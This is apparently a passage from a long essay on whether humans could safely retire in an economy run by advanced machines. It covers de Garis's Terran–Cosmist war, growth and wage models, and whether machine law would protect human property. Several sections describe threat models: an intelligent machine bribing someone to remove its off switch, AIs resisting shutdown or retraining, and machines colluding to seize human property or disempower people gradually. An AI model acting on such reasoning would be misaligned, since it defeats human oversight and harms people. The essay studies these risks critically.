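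In a simple model, the Terrans strike if their chance of survival by striking, minus a penalty for the harm of war, is greater than their chance of survival by waiting. The penalty is how much chance of survival they would give up to avoid the war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that striking gives humanity a 0.7 chance of survival, the penalty is 0.1, and waiting gives a 0.5 chance. Striking is then worth 0.6, so the Terrans go to war. If the Cosmists can make a promise that the Terrans are able to check, and this raises the chance of survival by waiting to 0.65, waiting becomes the better choice. This doesn't require either side to become weaker or the Terrans to like the Cosmists any better.

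It is hard to see what assurance the Cosmists could offer. Letting inspectors hold them to the legal limit would defeat their purpose in leaving Earth, which was to build machines above it. De Garis thought an off switch might work for a single isolated artilect. But people could switch off a network of them only by destroying all of it, which might ruin an economy that depended on it. An intelligent machine that knew about the switch would also have a strong reason to get rid of it, perhaps by bribing somebody with a cure for cancer. And if nobody can understand an evolved circuit, inspectors cannot check a promise about how it will behave.

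The Cosmists also have a commitment problem. If the Terrans promised to leave the colony in peace, the colonists could not be sure that a later government would keep the promise, so they would arm themselves, and their weapons would give the Terrans another reason to attack. Powell (2006), who reworked Fearon's theory, argues that the same basic mechanism lies behind preventive wars, attacks by states that gain from striking first, and conflicts over concessions that change the balance of power, such as Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938. All three appear in de Garis's story. An asteroid would be a concession of the Munich kind, since giving it up would give the other side the means to demand more.

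However, de Garis's own odds do not clearly support a first strike. He gave the Terrans at least a 50-50 chance of beating the Cosmists, and no chance of beating artilects that had decided to get rid of humans. If losing to the Cosmists means extinction, and the invented penalty for striking stays at 0.1, then a strike at even odds is worth 0.4. The Terrans should then strike only if they think artilects are more than 60 per cent likely to turn on them. If a lost war would leave the survivors no worse off than if they had waited, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. Elsewhere in the draft, de Garis conceded that the chance of extermination may be "remote".

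De Garis argued that Terrans will accept only zero risk. That rule can't settle whether they would attack, because a war they might lose is also a risk. His better argument is that fear clouds most people's judgement, and that nobody could calculate the danger from artilects well enough to calm them. The Terrans might therefore attack even if a careful estimate favored waiting.

In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, a mailing-list post about an interview with de Garis, the cryptographer Hal Finney (1997) said that both men imagined advanced machines leaving Earth, but that Moravec expected a period of stability afterwards and de Garis expected violence much sooner. They disagreed more about voters than about machines, since Moravec's voters let the emigrants leave, while de Garis's Terrans see the danger and refuse to let them go. If Moravec was right about how his story ends, the Terrans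 understand their position better than his pensioners do.

### The audience votes

De Garis often asked his lecture audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects, despite the risk that very advanced ones might decide to wipe humanity out. He had expected about one person in ten to say yes. The 2008 paper reports that the split was usually about even, between 40/60 and 60/40. He took this as a sign of how bitter the dispute would be.

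This is weak evidence. The voters had chosen to attend a lecture on the subject and had just listened to de Garis, who found artilects magnificent. He does not report how many lectures or voters there were. The question included a risk but gave no probability, so two people who voted differently may have imagined different odds. A yes vote in a lecture hall also had no consequences, and a no vote did not show that someone would kill over the issue. De Garis noticed that most of his listeners were torn, as he was, and people who are torn seem less likely to start a war than people who are certain.

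The votes also fit poorly with Cosmosia. De Garis expected most people to side with the Terrans once the danger was close, and in his scenario the size of that majority drives the Cosmists off the planet. If opinion stayed evenly split, the Cosmists would probably control some governments and would not need to hide on an asteroid.

### Might the camps never form?

Several readers told de Garis that the Cyborgs would end the dispute, because people would gradually become machines and machines would become part of human life. He replied that this could work only if everybody changed at the same speed. Some people would refuse, and rich countries could afford the change before poor ones. In the meantime, the Terrans would live among beings they feared and could not easily recognize. De Garis concluded that Cyborgs would make the first strike come sooner.

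The AI researcher Ben Goertzel agrees that Cyborgs do not settle the matter. A 2025 Mindplex article quotes him comparing the union of a human brain with a vastly superior machine to the union of a human brain with that of a cockroach or a bacterium. The writer, who also calls himself a Cosmist, answers that a small part can still shape the whole, just as an adult knows far more than he did at five but is recognizably the same person. This may reassure someone who is thinking of becoming a Cyborg, but it is much less reassuring to neighbours who want to know whether the result is dangerous to them. The writer expects a serious conflict, though he hopes it will stop short of war.

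De Garis's reply is stronger against the idea that everyone will convert than against the idea that enough people will convert to prevent a war. A Terran movement has to be large and angry to purge its opponents, and each person who accepts an implant, or whose daughter does, is harder to recruit. De Garis admitted that this possibility was hard to judge, and that billions of people might try becoming Cyborgs once they saw their friends benefit.

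Another reader objected that progress might be too fast for any of this to happen. If machines went from the first signs of real intelligence to overwhelming superiority in a few years, people would find out whether they were hostile while still arguing about it. De Garis said this question made him think more than any other he received. He conceded that there would then be no debate and no war between Cosmists and Terrans, though there might be one between humans and artilects. But he expected the machines' progress to take decades, because neuroscientists would have to work out the brain piece by piece. He thought real progress on artificial brains was at least fifty years away, and that the public, once frightened, would need only five or ten years to organize.

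In de Garis's story, Earth bans artilects first, and the Cosmists then leave to build them somewhere else. In 2026, companies on Earth are openly building the strongest AI systems, with large workforces and paying customers. This fits what he said about economic momentum much better than it fits his secret society. If this continues, the first artilects will appear on Earth, and any separation will have to come afterwards. The Terrans could not then protect themselves by watching the asteroid belt, and would have to either stop companies in their own countries before those companies succeeded or rely on the machines to leave.

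## Could people live on investment income?

Economists have described a version of this arrangement in which people own part of the machine economy and live as rentiers, on income from property instead of work. People would not have to fight over the machines or vote for a pension. This version depends on the prediction that machines will make human work almost worthless while making capital, which is everything productive except labour, more rewarding to own than ever.

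### How wages fall while capital income soars

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson took a standard growth model, in which output depends on technology, labour, computers and other capital, and let computers compete with people for jobs once computers became cheap enough. He assumed that the human population grows by 1.5 per cent a year, general technology improves by 1 per cent a year, and the price of computers halves every two years. He also assumed that investors always want the same rate of interest, capital never wears out, and new machines can start work immediately.

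While computers are expensive, they do only the few jobs that suit them best. This raises human wages, because each job done well makes the other jobs more valuable. Once a machine costs less than the wages it could earn, investors start building machine workers, and wages fall to the cost of adding another machine worker, as in Shulman and Bostrom's argument about digital minds. From then on, wages fall as fast as computer prices, which halve every two years in this model. After twenty years, wages are about a thousandth of their old level, possibly below human subsistence.

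Growth speeds up at the same time. Hanson gave labour a weight of 0.25 in production, computers 0.02 and other capital 0.5. A weight of 0.25 means that 1 per cent more labour raises output by about a quarter of a per cent. A price that halves every two years falls at a continuous rate of about 34.7 per cent a year, so without machine workers the economy grows by

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3% a year.

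The division allows for the fact that some of the extra output becomes new capital, which raises output again. When machines can do human jobs, labour's weight moves over to computers and human population growth drops out:

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45% a year.

Output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Hanson concluded that income per person could rise rapidly even as wages collapsed, if people kept a constant fraction of all capital. That capital might include the machine workers, or the debts those workers owe for their own construction. The machines would get poorer because their numbers would grow faster than output. In *What the Future Holds*, published on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan summarized this as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots." Julian Simon expected growing populations to get richer, and Thomas Malthus expected them to grow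 until everyone could barely live. Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* applies similar reasoning to an economy of uploads, in which ordinary humans retire and live on what they own.

Hanson's one exception is that some customers may pay extra to have a real human serve them, perhaps for the status. If they keep spending a fixed fraction of income this way, human wages rise with the economy again. Keeping a weight of 0.05 for such jobs slows growth only a little, with output doubling every 27 months.

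Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, is more hopeful about wages in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computation, including physical work through the machines they control, and that the supply of computation will grow without limit. An economy can't keep growing without expanding what he calls bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, but it can grow without expanding supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality. In his model, computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

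An employer will then pay a worker no more for an hour's work than the value of the computation a machine would need to do it. Wages level off while the economy keeps growing with its computing power, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and 10^54 for all the computers people might one day build. On those figures, eight billion brains would supply less than one part in 10^26 of the total.

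Restrepo also argues that total wages would end up higher than they are now. Suppose one worker in a hundred moved to a zone without the new technology and worked as people used to. Together they would earn a hundredth of the old total. If they had been earning less than that outside the zone, their move would have raised the economy's output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they must have been earning at least that much.

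This argument assumes that the people in the zone need nothing except their own labour. If they also need land or energy, they have to bid for it against the machine economy, and Restrepo accepts that the argument then fails. He replies that wages and rents combined would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". This is true of humanity as a whole, but a tenant could lose most of his wage while his landlord gained more than that.

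*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, by the research group Epoch AI, bases its argument on this scarcity. In its model, doubling both labour and capital can less than double output because some other input is limited. If each doubling multiplied output by 2^0.9, for example, a millionfold increase in both would cut wages to about a quarter of their old level. Better technology could offset the fall for a while, but Epoch AI expects progress to slow in the long run, leaving land and energy as the main limits. It thinks it highly plausible that wages will then drop below subsistence.

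Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* also considers the possibility that limits on land or energy will eventually stop growth. A later edition of this review concludes that wages may rise or fall, because they are a falling share of rapidly growing output. The models therefore differ on whether a person could still survive on a wage. They predict much more consistently that nobody's wage will keep up with income from capital unless customers insist on human service.

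### A vote or a title

A pension like Moravec's depends on a tax that voters can change every year, whereas people who own assets can receive income from them without a vote, for as long as courts honour their ownership. Restrepo mentions both possibilities: a universal income funded by redistribution, and public ownership of computation with the returns shared out.

The best-known proposal for titles in this setting is James Albus's, which Moravec mentioned. In the early 1980s, Albus suggested that trusts should own the automated industries and that every citizen should hold stock in the trusts. Most people would live on the income from their stock, and those who squandered it could work for others. Albus was still promoting a new form of capitalism thirty years later. *Path to a Better World* (Albus, 2011) has a chapter on what he called "Peoples' Capitalism".

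The lawyer Louis Kelso wanted people to own capital for a more political reason. In a text distributed by the Kelso Institute (2014), he argued that freedom in an industrial society depends on each household's right to produce goods as well as consume them. As machines produce more of the goods, more households have to contribute to production by owning machines. On this view, a pensioner is less free than a shareholder with the same income, because the pensioner only consumes.

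Under Albus's plan, selling one's stock becomes a serious danger only when automation is complete, because people without stock can't support themselves by working if wages are below subsistence. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, warn that someone who squandered his capital could never recover, and neither could his heirs. They suggest that a government might have to limit how fast people spend, which would be very unusual today. A trust could limit spending too, by paying out income and forbidding sales. It would also have to provide for children born after the original distribution, either by issuing them new stock or by relying on their parents to leave them enough.

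A pension paid from taxes avoids these problems, because nobody can sell next year's pension outright or forget to leave one to a child. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, work out when all national income would flow to the owners of capital, and favour a basic income paid from taxes. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, model policies for a "singularity" in which machines dominate human labour. They find that, under plausible conditions, a government could compensate the losers with taxes that do not distort the economy. People can't reduce such a tax by working or saving less. The usual example is a tax on land, because taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it.

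Another advantage of a tax that takes a fixed fraction of all income is that the pension it pays for grows as fast as the economy, however much the pensioners spend. People who live off a fund must withdraw their living expenses from it, so it grows more slowly than a fund whose owner spends nothing.

### Getting richer while falling behind

Suppose that all wealth earns 30 per cent a year, that machines reinvest everything, and that humans spend 5 per cent of their wealth each year. These numbers are invented, though Hanson's economy grows even faster. Machine wealth then grows by 30 per cent a year and human wealth by 25 per cent. After 100 years, human wealth is about five billion times its starting amount (1.25^100), and machine wealth is about 250 billion times its starting amount (1.30^100). The ratio of human wealth to machine wealth has fallen to about 2 per cent of its starting value.

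How much this reduces the human wealth share, the fraction of all wealth that humans own, depends on its starting level. If humans begin with 90 per cent, they have about 15 per cent after a century, and if they begin with 50 per cent, they have less than 2 per cent. In both cases, every generation is far richer than its parents, and the human share falls without machines taking anyone's property.

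Hanson promised soaring incomes on the assumption that people kept a constant fraction of capital. The calculation shows that their fraction will shrink if they spend and the machines do not, though they can still get much richer. Thrift would slow the decline a good deal. If people spent only 1 per cent of their wealth a year, the ratio of their wealth to the machines' would still be 46 per cent of its starting value after a century. If they instead spent 5 per cent and earned a return of 25 per cent, less than the machines earned, the ratio would fall to about a thirtieth of one per cent of its starting value.

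No planet could support growth like this for long, and returns would fall as the economy reached its limits. If the return dropped to 3 per cent and people went on spending 5 per cent of their remaining capital each year, 87 per cent of it would be gone after a century. Rentiers would therefore have to cut their spending when growth slowed, after becoming used to getting richer every year.

### The price of the ground

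A falling share of wealth does people little harm when they are buying things robots can make. If the machines own a thousand times as much as a retired couple, they can build the couple a house and still build whatever they want for themselves. But nobody can make more of the Earth's surface. If the price of land also rises by 30 per cent a year, the human portfolio that has grown five billion times larger buys only about 2 per cent as much land as before. A couple whose shares would once have bought a fifty-hectare farm could then buy only one hectare. The same would happen with energy if supply could not keep up with demand.

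A price rise of 30 per cent a year is close to the worst case. Land usually pays rent as well as gaining value, so if its price alone rose as fast as other investments grew, land would be the better investment. Investors would immediately bid up its price, leaving less room for it to rise later. People's portfolio buys less land over time if the price of land rises faster than their wealth, which grows 25 per cent a year in this example. If land prices rise 27 per cent a year, the portfolio buys a fifth as much land after a century. If they rise 20 per cent a year, it buys 59 times as much.

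How fast land prices would rise depends partly on the natural-resource share, the part of all income that goes to the owners of land, minerals and other resources. Trammell and Patel put it at about 5 per cent today. They think it may stay low for a long time but would presumably approach 100 per cent if people filled the world with solar panels and robot factories. Even a constant 5 per cent could be a problem for people living on investment income, because total rents would grow as fast as the economy, and faster than their wealth if they spend some of it. Resources in space could ease the pressure on land prices by giving the machines somewhere else to buy.

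People who already own the land they need would not have to buy it at the new price. They might have somewhere to live and grow food even if they owned only a tiny fraction of the world's wealth. This makes land safer for a retired human than shares of the same value. Selling it would be risky even at an excellent price. If land prices rose by 30 per cent a year, somebody who sold a farm and lived on the proceeds could buy back only two-thirds of it after ten years.

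Landowners could still face a tax on the value of their land. Suppose a family's land is worth a tenth as much as its shares, and the family pays 1 per cent of the land's value in tax each year. If the land gains 30 per cent a year and the shares 25, after a century the land is worth five times as much as the shares. The annual tax is then 5 per cent of the shares' value, which would double what the family withdraws from them each year.

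Most homeowners also own less land than they may think. Trammell and Patel point out that the median American house costs about $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a house's value comes from the building or from being close to other people, and Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less in an automated economy.

### Who would own anything?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people vastly better off even as wages collapse, because people also earn income from investments. Mechanize, which published the essay, is trying to automate work. The essay's conclusion fits Hanson's model, but most people can benefit only if they own investments or receive money from those who do.

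Many people now own almost no investments. According to Trammell and Patel, the wealthiest 1 per cent of American households owned 54 per cent of the publicly traded stock held by American households in 2023, the next 9 per cent owned 39 per cent, and the poorer half owned 1 per cent. The average household in the top 1 per cent therefore owned about 2,700 times as much stock as the average household in the poorer half. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no stock. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

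The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and Trammell and Patel think it is well over 0.9 for publicly traded stock. If wages disappeared and nothing else changed, the income figure would rise towards the figures for wealth. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

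Many poor countries have grown quickly by importing equipment that made their workers more productive. If equipment no longer needs workers, a country without capital has little to attract that equipment. Trammell and Patel are less hopeful than Moravec that land and raw materials would make up for this. Natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners already own many of those in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

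Trammell and Patel then argue that inequality would keep getting worse. Thomas Piketty claimed in his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that wealth concentrates over time because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. When there are more hammers than workers to use them, hammers become less valuable and labor becomes more valuable, so saving by the rich pushes wages up and returns down. But once robots can replace workers completely, they can use the extra hammers, so extra capital keeps earning returns and nothing stops wealth from concentrating.

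In the long run, almost everything would then belong to the people who started out richest and saved most, or to their heirs. Successful investors would also have to take the right amount of risk. Under idealized conditions, investors who follow something like the Kelly rule, a formula that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, end up with nearly all the wealth. Many of the fastest-growing companies are private, and ordinary savers can't buy into them. The share of American corporate capital in private firms has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. As in the calculation about humans and machines, a family trust that never spends anything will outgrow a family that spends.

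Trammell and Patel propose a steep tax on large fortunes, which has to apply worldwide because investors can move. They would tax big inheritances at especially high rates and perhaps give every newborn a payment. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, an investor who puts all new money in a low-tax country needs around a decade to have twice as much there as in the high-tax one, but only a year if capital earns 100 per cent. They add that capital might move to international waters or outer space, where no country has jurisdiction. In a retirement arrangement, most capital would already be in space.

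Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that labour's share of income falls to zero only in extreme cases, where machines are perfect substitutes for people or capital grows without limit. For capital to grow without limit, each new machine must always earn more than its loss in value plus the return investors want for waiting. Rapid progress makes this harder because it makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want 3 per cent, the return has to stay above 33 per cent however many machines there are. Otherwise capital eventually stops growing, and labour might keep 20 or 30 per cent of income.

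Restrepo's model assumes the unlimited growth in computation that Albrecht doubts, so it does not answer this objection. But even if labour kept 20 per cent of income, retired humans would not necessarily be safe. That money might go to a few people with rare skills, or to so many people that each received very little.

Albrecht also argues that a tax on capital would hurt workers. Investors who can't get the return they want will save less, so companies will have fewer machines for people to work with, and wages will fall. This is a good reason to be careful with the tax while people still depend on wages, but it matters much less once they have retired and no longer earn wages. Slower growth would still be a drawback, as Trammell and Patel acknowledge.

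Ben Thompson gives a different reply in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He argues that if robots can do everything, everyone can have everything, and it hardly matters who owns the robots. He also doubts that today's property laws would survive such powerful AI, and he expects people to keep wanting and paying for human company, art and podcasts. His argument about abundance works for food and clothing but not for land. The continued demand for human work resembles Hanson's exception and might spread money among humans, but it would not bring them any more from the machine economy unless some of the customers were machines or owned machines.

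A reader's comment under Trammell and Patel's essay objects that AIs will probably own the capital eventually, and that the human share will fall to roughly zero. New kinds of capital would appear too quickly for people to understand them, and AIs would know much better which were worth buying. Trammell and Patel assume that humans will have the best AI advisers available. That helps only if the advisers put their clients first, and even a small gap between human and AI returns would greatly reduce the human share over a century.

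Trammell and Patel dismiss taxes on natural resources as a cure for inequality, because such taxes can't raise more than the resources earn. But a retirement arrangement doesn't need to make people as rich as the machines. If the economy grew a hundredfold and resources still earned 5 per cent of all income, that 5 per cent would be five times the world's total output today. The revenue would rise with the rents that threaten people who own no land. If the government divided it equally, someone with an average amount of land would get back about as much as they paid. Machines could not avoid the tax by moving the land into space, but people would still need a way to make them pay.

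## Would law and property keep protecting people?

A share certificate or a land tax is worth something only if the strongest parties accept it. If machines do nearly all the work, they will presumably also guard property and enforce judgments, and people will rely on machines to uphold their claims against other machines. Hanson thinks this could work, because the machines would need law for their own purposes.

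### Hanson's case

Hanson set out the idea in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that someone who had to retire abroad would look for low prices, company they liked and protection from thieves, rather than a nation of weak or stupid people. He compared a future full of far more capable machines to that foreign country. Retired humans would have few skills to sell there, so whether the machines respected property would matter much more to them than what the machines valued. In such a rich universe, he expected their savings to buy "a comfortable if not central place".

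He expects the machines to respect property because machines with different aims would need a way to settle disputes without fighting, so they would keep some kind of law among themselves. Humans would hold their property under the same law. If the machines robbed humans, they would all learn that a majority can get away with robbing a minority, and each would have to wonder whether it might be in the next minority. So even machines that didn't care about humans could have a selfish reason to leave them alone.

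The next day, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson compared humans in this future to today's retirees. The rest of society could seize the property of pensioners, the sick or the idle rich, but it doesn't. The robbery would be hard to organize. The victims would hear about it early, retaliate, and suggest other people to rob instead. Their relatives, friends and business partners would suffer too. Hanson quoted an example from his 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First*, in which short people could kill all the tall people tonight but would have to worry that the blonds might be next.

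In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson therefore recommends playing down the difference between humans and machines, having both use the same institutions to keep the peace, and strictly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts. If strict enforcement became deeply entrenched, machines would hesitate to break those contracts for fear of damaging everything else that depends on contracts.

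*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on LessWrong, examines how much the protection of law depends on human nature. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants. Law prevents this when a very large group commits in advance to side with the victim of any attack. Somebody who wants to turn that group against a minority has to recruit most of it, and anyone he approaches may report him. Machines without empathy would face the same difficulty. On this account, the gap in power between humans and machines matters less than the balance of power among the machines. If three machines were stronger than everyone else combined, they could agree to rob the others far more easily than millions could.

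The post also describes a weakness in the comparison with pensioners. Most people would not want to rob the elderly even if they could do it safely, so it is unclear whether law or sympathy protects them. A better test would be how societies treat people whom the majority would gladly rob, such as hated minorities. The post's guess, made without close study of the question, is that law still gives these people some protection.

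People also worry less about being next when an obvious line separates them from the victims. Each machine can expect the others to side with the machines, and once humans have lost their property, there may be no equally obvious line dividing the machines. The post therefore expresses hope for a confusing mixture of robots, humans and combinations of the two, and warns against giving humans and machines separate laws.

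A retirement arrangement separates humans on Earth from their machine descendants in space, and Moravec's escape clause puts emigrants outside human law when they leave. Hanson noted that violence is more common between groups that live apart, and thought banishing uploads to space might be unwise. His argument therefore supports humans living off shares in companies across the solar system more than it supports humans living on pensions on a separate planet.

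In an exchange with Hanson about *The Age of Em* (Econlib, 2016), Bryan Caplan argued that human property would be at risk because ems would experience thousands of years in one human year. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, he calculated, the chance in a single human year would be around 40 per cent. Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would follow the year or two of the em era.

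Caplan's figure implies about a hundred generations a year, all equally dangerous. At that rate, people would have less than a 1 per cent chance of keeping their property for ten years. But if law gets harder to break the longer it lasts, as Hanson hopes, later generations should be less dangerous. If the risk fell by 2 per cent with each generation, the total chance of a seizure would never rise above about 22 per cent. Neither offered evidence about how the risk would change.

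### Laws that leave people out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like present methods. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reject arguments like Hanson's even if machines do keep laws. They doubt that many separate machines would exist, because one might get far enough ahead to control the world, or several might merge or build a joint successor. A single ruling machine would have no equals, so it would not need laws to keep the peace with them.

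Yudkowsky and Soares think that if there were many machines, the machines could respect one another's property and ignore everyone else's. A farmer who takes eggs from a hen does not get a reputation as a thief, and his neighbours keep trading with him. A machine that took land from humans might likewise not lose standing among other machines.

Machines might also be able to overcome the fear that they would be robbed next. Human conspirators can't read each other's minds, so they have to worry about betrayal. Machines might be able to inspect one another's minds, redesign themselves to be easy to check, or build a third machine that they all trust. A machine that could verify that its partners meant to rob only humans would have little to fear from joining them. Humans could not join these agreements because they couldn't tell an honest machine design from a fraudulent one.

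Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions. The mice decide by running across a board with the options written on it, and the human residents are supposed to obey. Nobody can predict how this government would end, but it would be surprising if the mice still had any real power some years later.

The mice are a better comparison than the hen because they start out as owners, as humans would. Machines would have to remove existing owners from the law, which is harder than never including them. But the example leaves out what Hanson relies on most, a long period in which the residents build their own contracts, debts and companies around the mice's property. After that, cancelling the mice's property rights might hurt many residents who had done business with them. Machines could limit such damage by cancelling only the titles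 that humans still held and honouring those that machines had already bought.

Whether law and property keep protecting people depends largely on whether machines can check one another's intentions. If they can't do so fully, they have more reason to keep rules that apply to everyone. Nobody knows whether such checks are possible for minds this complicated, and a check would stay reliable only until the machines were next redesigned.

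### Giving machines something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving machines a stake in human law by letting advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who injure them, as corporations can. The proposal is meant for AIs that are at least as capable as people, can make long-term plans and have goals that only partly match human goals.

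Under present law, a company owns such an AI. On AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, Peter Salib explained that the AI is worth more to its owner the more closely its goals match the owner's (*Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, 2025). The company therefore has a reason to switch off or retrain an AI with different goals, and the AI has a reason to resist. Threats of further punishment have little effect on an AI that already expects to be switched off.

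Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma that uses hypothetical payoffs. If humans and AIs attack each other, each side gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein rely on ordinary trade to keep the peace. A peace treaty would not solve the problem, because if either side won a war there might be no court left to punish it. But a court could enforce a smaller bargain, such as one in which an AI might invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time. They suppose that each trade is worth 3 to each side, while a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker. Trade can continue, whereas an attack ends it, and after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than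 it would have gained by attacking.

This helps, but mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading peacefully. Peace therefore still requires some trust, though less as trade becomes more valuable. If all future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice only if a side is more than 50 per cent sure that the other will not attack. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17 per cent.

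Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting, which means giving less weight to gains that come later. They say that including it would generally mean only that it takes more trades to make peace the better choice. This is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300, far below 5,000. To exceed 5,000, the discount has to be below 3 ÷ 5,000, or 0.06 per cent per trade. It might be that small for two sides that trade many times a day. But the same arithmetic applies if the trades become less valuable, as is likely when machines outgrow human help.

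Salib and Goldstein accept this limit. If humans have nothing to offer, they write, private law rights "will generate no human safety", and the AIs' best strategy is again to seize what humans own. AIs might still buy human resources for a while, because a war would destroy some of those resources, but this reason for peace disappears once the AIs have bought what they want. In a footnote, they suggest that people could hold out longer with a "dead hand", a system that would destroy resources the AIs value if they took over, though this would protect people by deterrence rather than by law.

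They therefore hope that human work will stay valuable, partly through comparative advantage. Suppose a machine earns $1,000 an hour designing drugs and could do a clerk's whole day of filing in one minute. That minute is worth about $17 in drug design, so the machine gains by paying the clerk anything less than $17 to do the filing, even though the machine is better at it.

But Restrepo's ceiling on wages still applies, so if another copy of the machine costs a few cents to run, the clerk can't charge more than that. Comparative advantage also shows only that machines gain more by trading with people than by ignoring them. They could gain even more by robbing people. If the clerk's work is worth $17 a day to the machines, and the land and energy she uses could earn them $1,000 a day, they lose money by letting her keep that land and energy.

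Retired humans are an especially hard case because they do not work. They could rent out their land, which would give them something to trade indefinitely. The rent might be large, but machines could stop paying it by seizing the land. Their only selfish reason not to may be their own need for a legal system that protects owners in general. Salib and Goldstein's proposal might therefore keep the peace while machines still need people, but after that, peace would depend on whether Hanson's argument is right.

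The evidence that Salib and Goldstein cite also fits the earlier period better, because it all comes from cases where each side could still gain from the other's work. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review counted about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as linking it with conflict.

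### Institutions that no longer need people

People might also lose their protection through ordinary competition, without any machine attacking them or breaking the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how this could happen. Businesses need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have had a reason to keep people reasonably well off, even when their leaders cared little about them. As AI does more of the work, institutions that rely less on people can outcompete those that rely on them more, which puts every institution under pressure to reduce its reliance on people.

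When people lose influence in one area, they then lose it in others. A company that employs almost nobody can use its profits to influence politics and culture, and a government that raises its revenue from such companies has less reason to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without any sudden advance in AI, and that preventing it would take international coordination, extensive regulation and new basic research.

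In the resource curse, governments that live on oil or minerals neglect their people because they don't need their taxes. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI to have the same effect on states and companies everywhere, though they don't consider this inevitable. They propose stronger democratic institutions and technology that keeps people economically relevant, but the second remedy would mean not retiring.

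These arguments cast doubt on Moravec's pension, which depends on a human vote. Officials accept election results partly because they can't easily run a country if its workers and soldiers refuse to cooperate. Retired voters have no work to withhold, and if machines also serve as the police and the army, the vote takes effect only if the machines are willing to obey it.

Even machines that followed every legal procedure could change the law to people's disadvantage. A reader commenting under Hanson's reply to Chalmers imagines 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. They would subsidize oxygen for everyone already alive who needs it, but people born later would have to buy their own. The reader adds that hyperinflation could wipe out humans' inherited wealth. In both examples, people would keep their property rights, but those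 rights would lose most of their usefulness. Salib and Goldstein think AIs probably don't need political rights. Withholding those rights would prevent such votes for as long as the AIs accepted having no say.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which people lose power gradually, finds that these accounts all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. People's bargaining power depends on when that progress stops. If it stalled while companies still needed human supervisors and technicians, or if frightened voters halted it in time, people would keep much of their power. A retirement arrangement starts later, when machines can already support everyone, so the objection is more reassuring for people now than for the retired humans in these stories.

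*Liberalism Forever* (2026) offers a more hopeful view, arguing that the usual reasons for markets and democracy remain largely sound in the far future, and that some become stronger. Markets would still gather information and encourage innovation, and democratic institutions could still correct errors and commit to peaceful redistribution. The paper argues for adapting these institutions rather than designing radical new ones, such as the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would think carefully about its values before doing anything irreversible.

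The claim about redistribution matters most to pensioners. A democracy can make a credible promise to support people because they can vote out a government that breaks it. If machines can't vote, the promise depends on their obeying a government much weaker than they are, and if they can, they will soon outnumber humans. Markets are even less of a safeguard, since a market can work very efficiently for its participants after a whole class of former owners has lost everything.

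### Samurai, tribes and pensioners

Governments have faced classes of people who held old claims to income or land but had little power to defend those claims. Under Japan's Tokugawa rulers, samurai received hereditary stipends in return for military and official service. The government that took power in 1868 inherited these payments, which made up about a third of its spending. In 1873 it introduced conscription and no longer needed a hereditary class of soldiers. In 1876 it forced the samurai to exchange their stipends for government bonds, which paid less than the stipends had, with the largest cuts for those who had received the most. Samurai in the Satsuma region rebelled the next year, and the conscript army defeated them. The government printed money to pay for the war, and by 1880 the price of rice had roughly doubled, so the fixed interest on the bonds bought about half as much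 rice.

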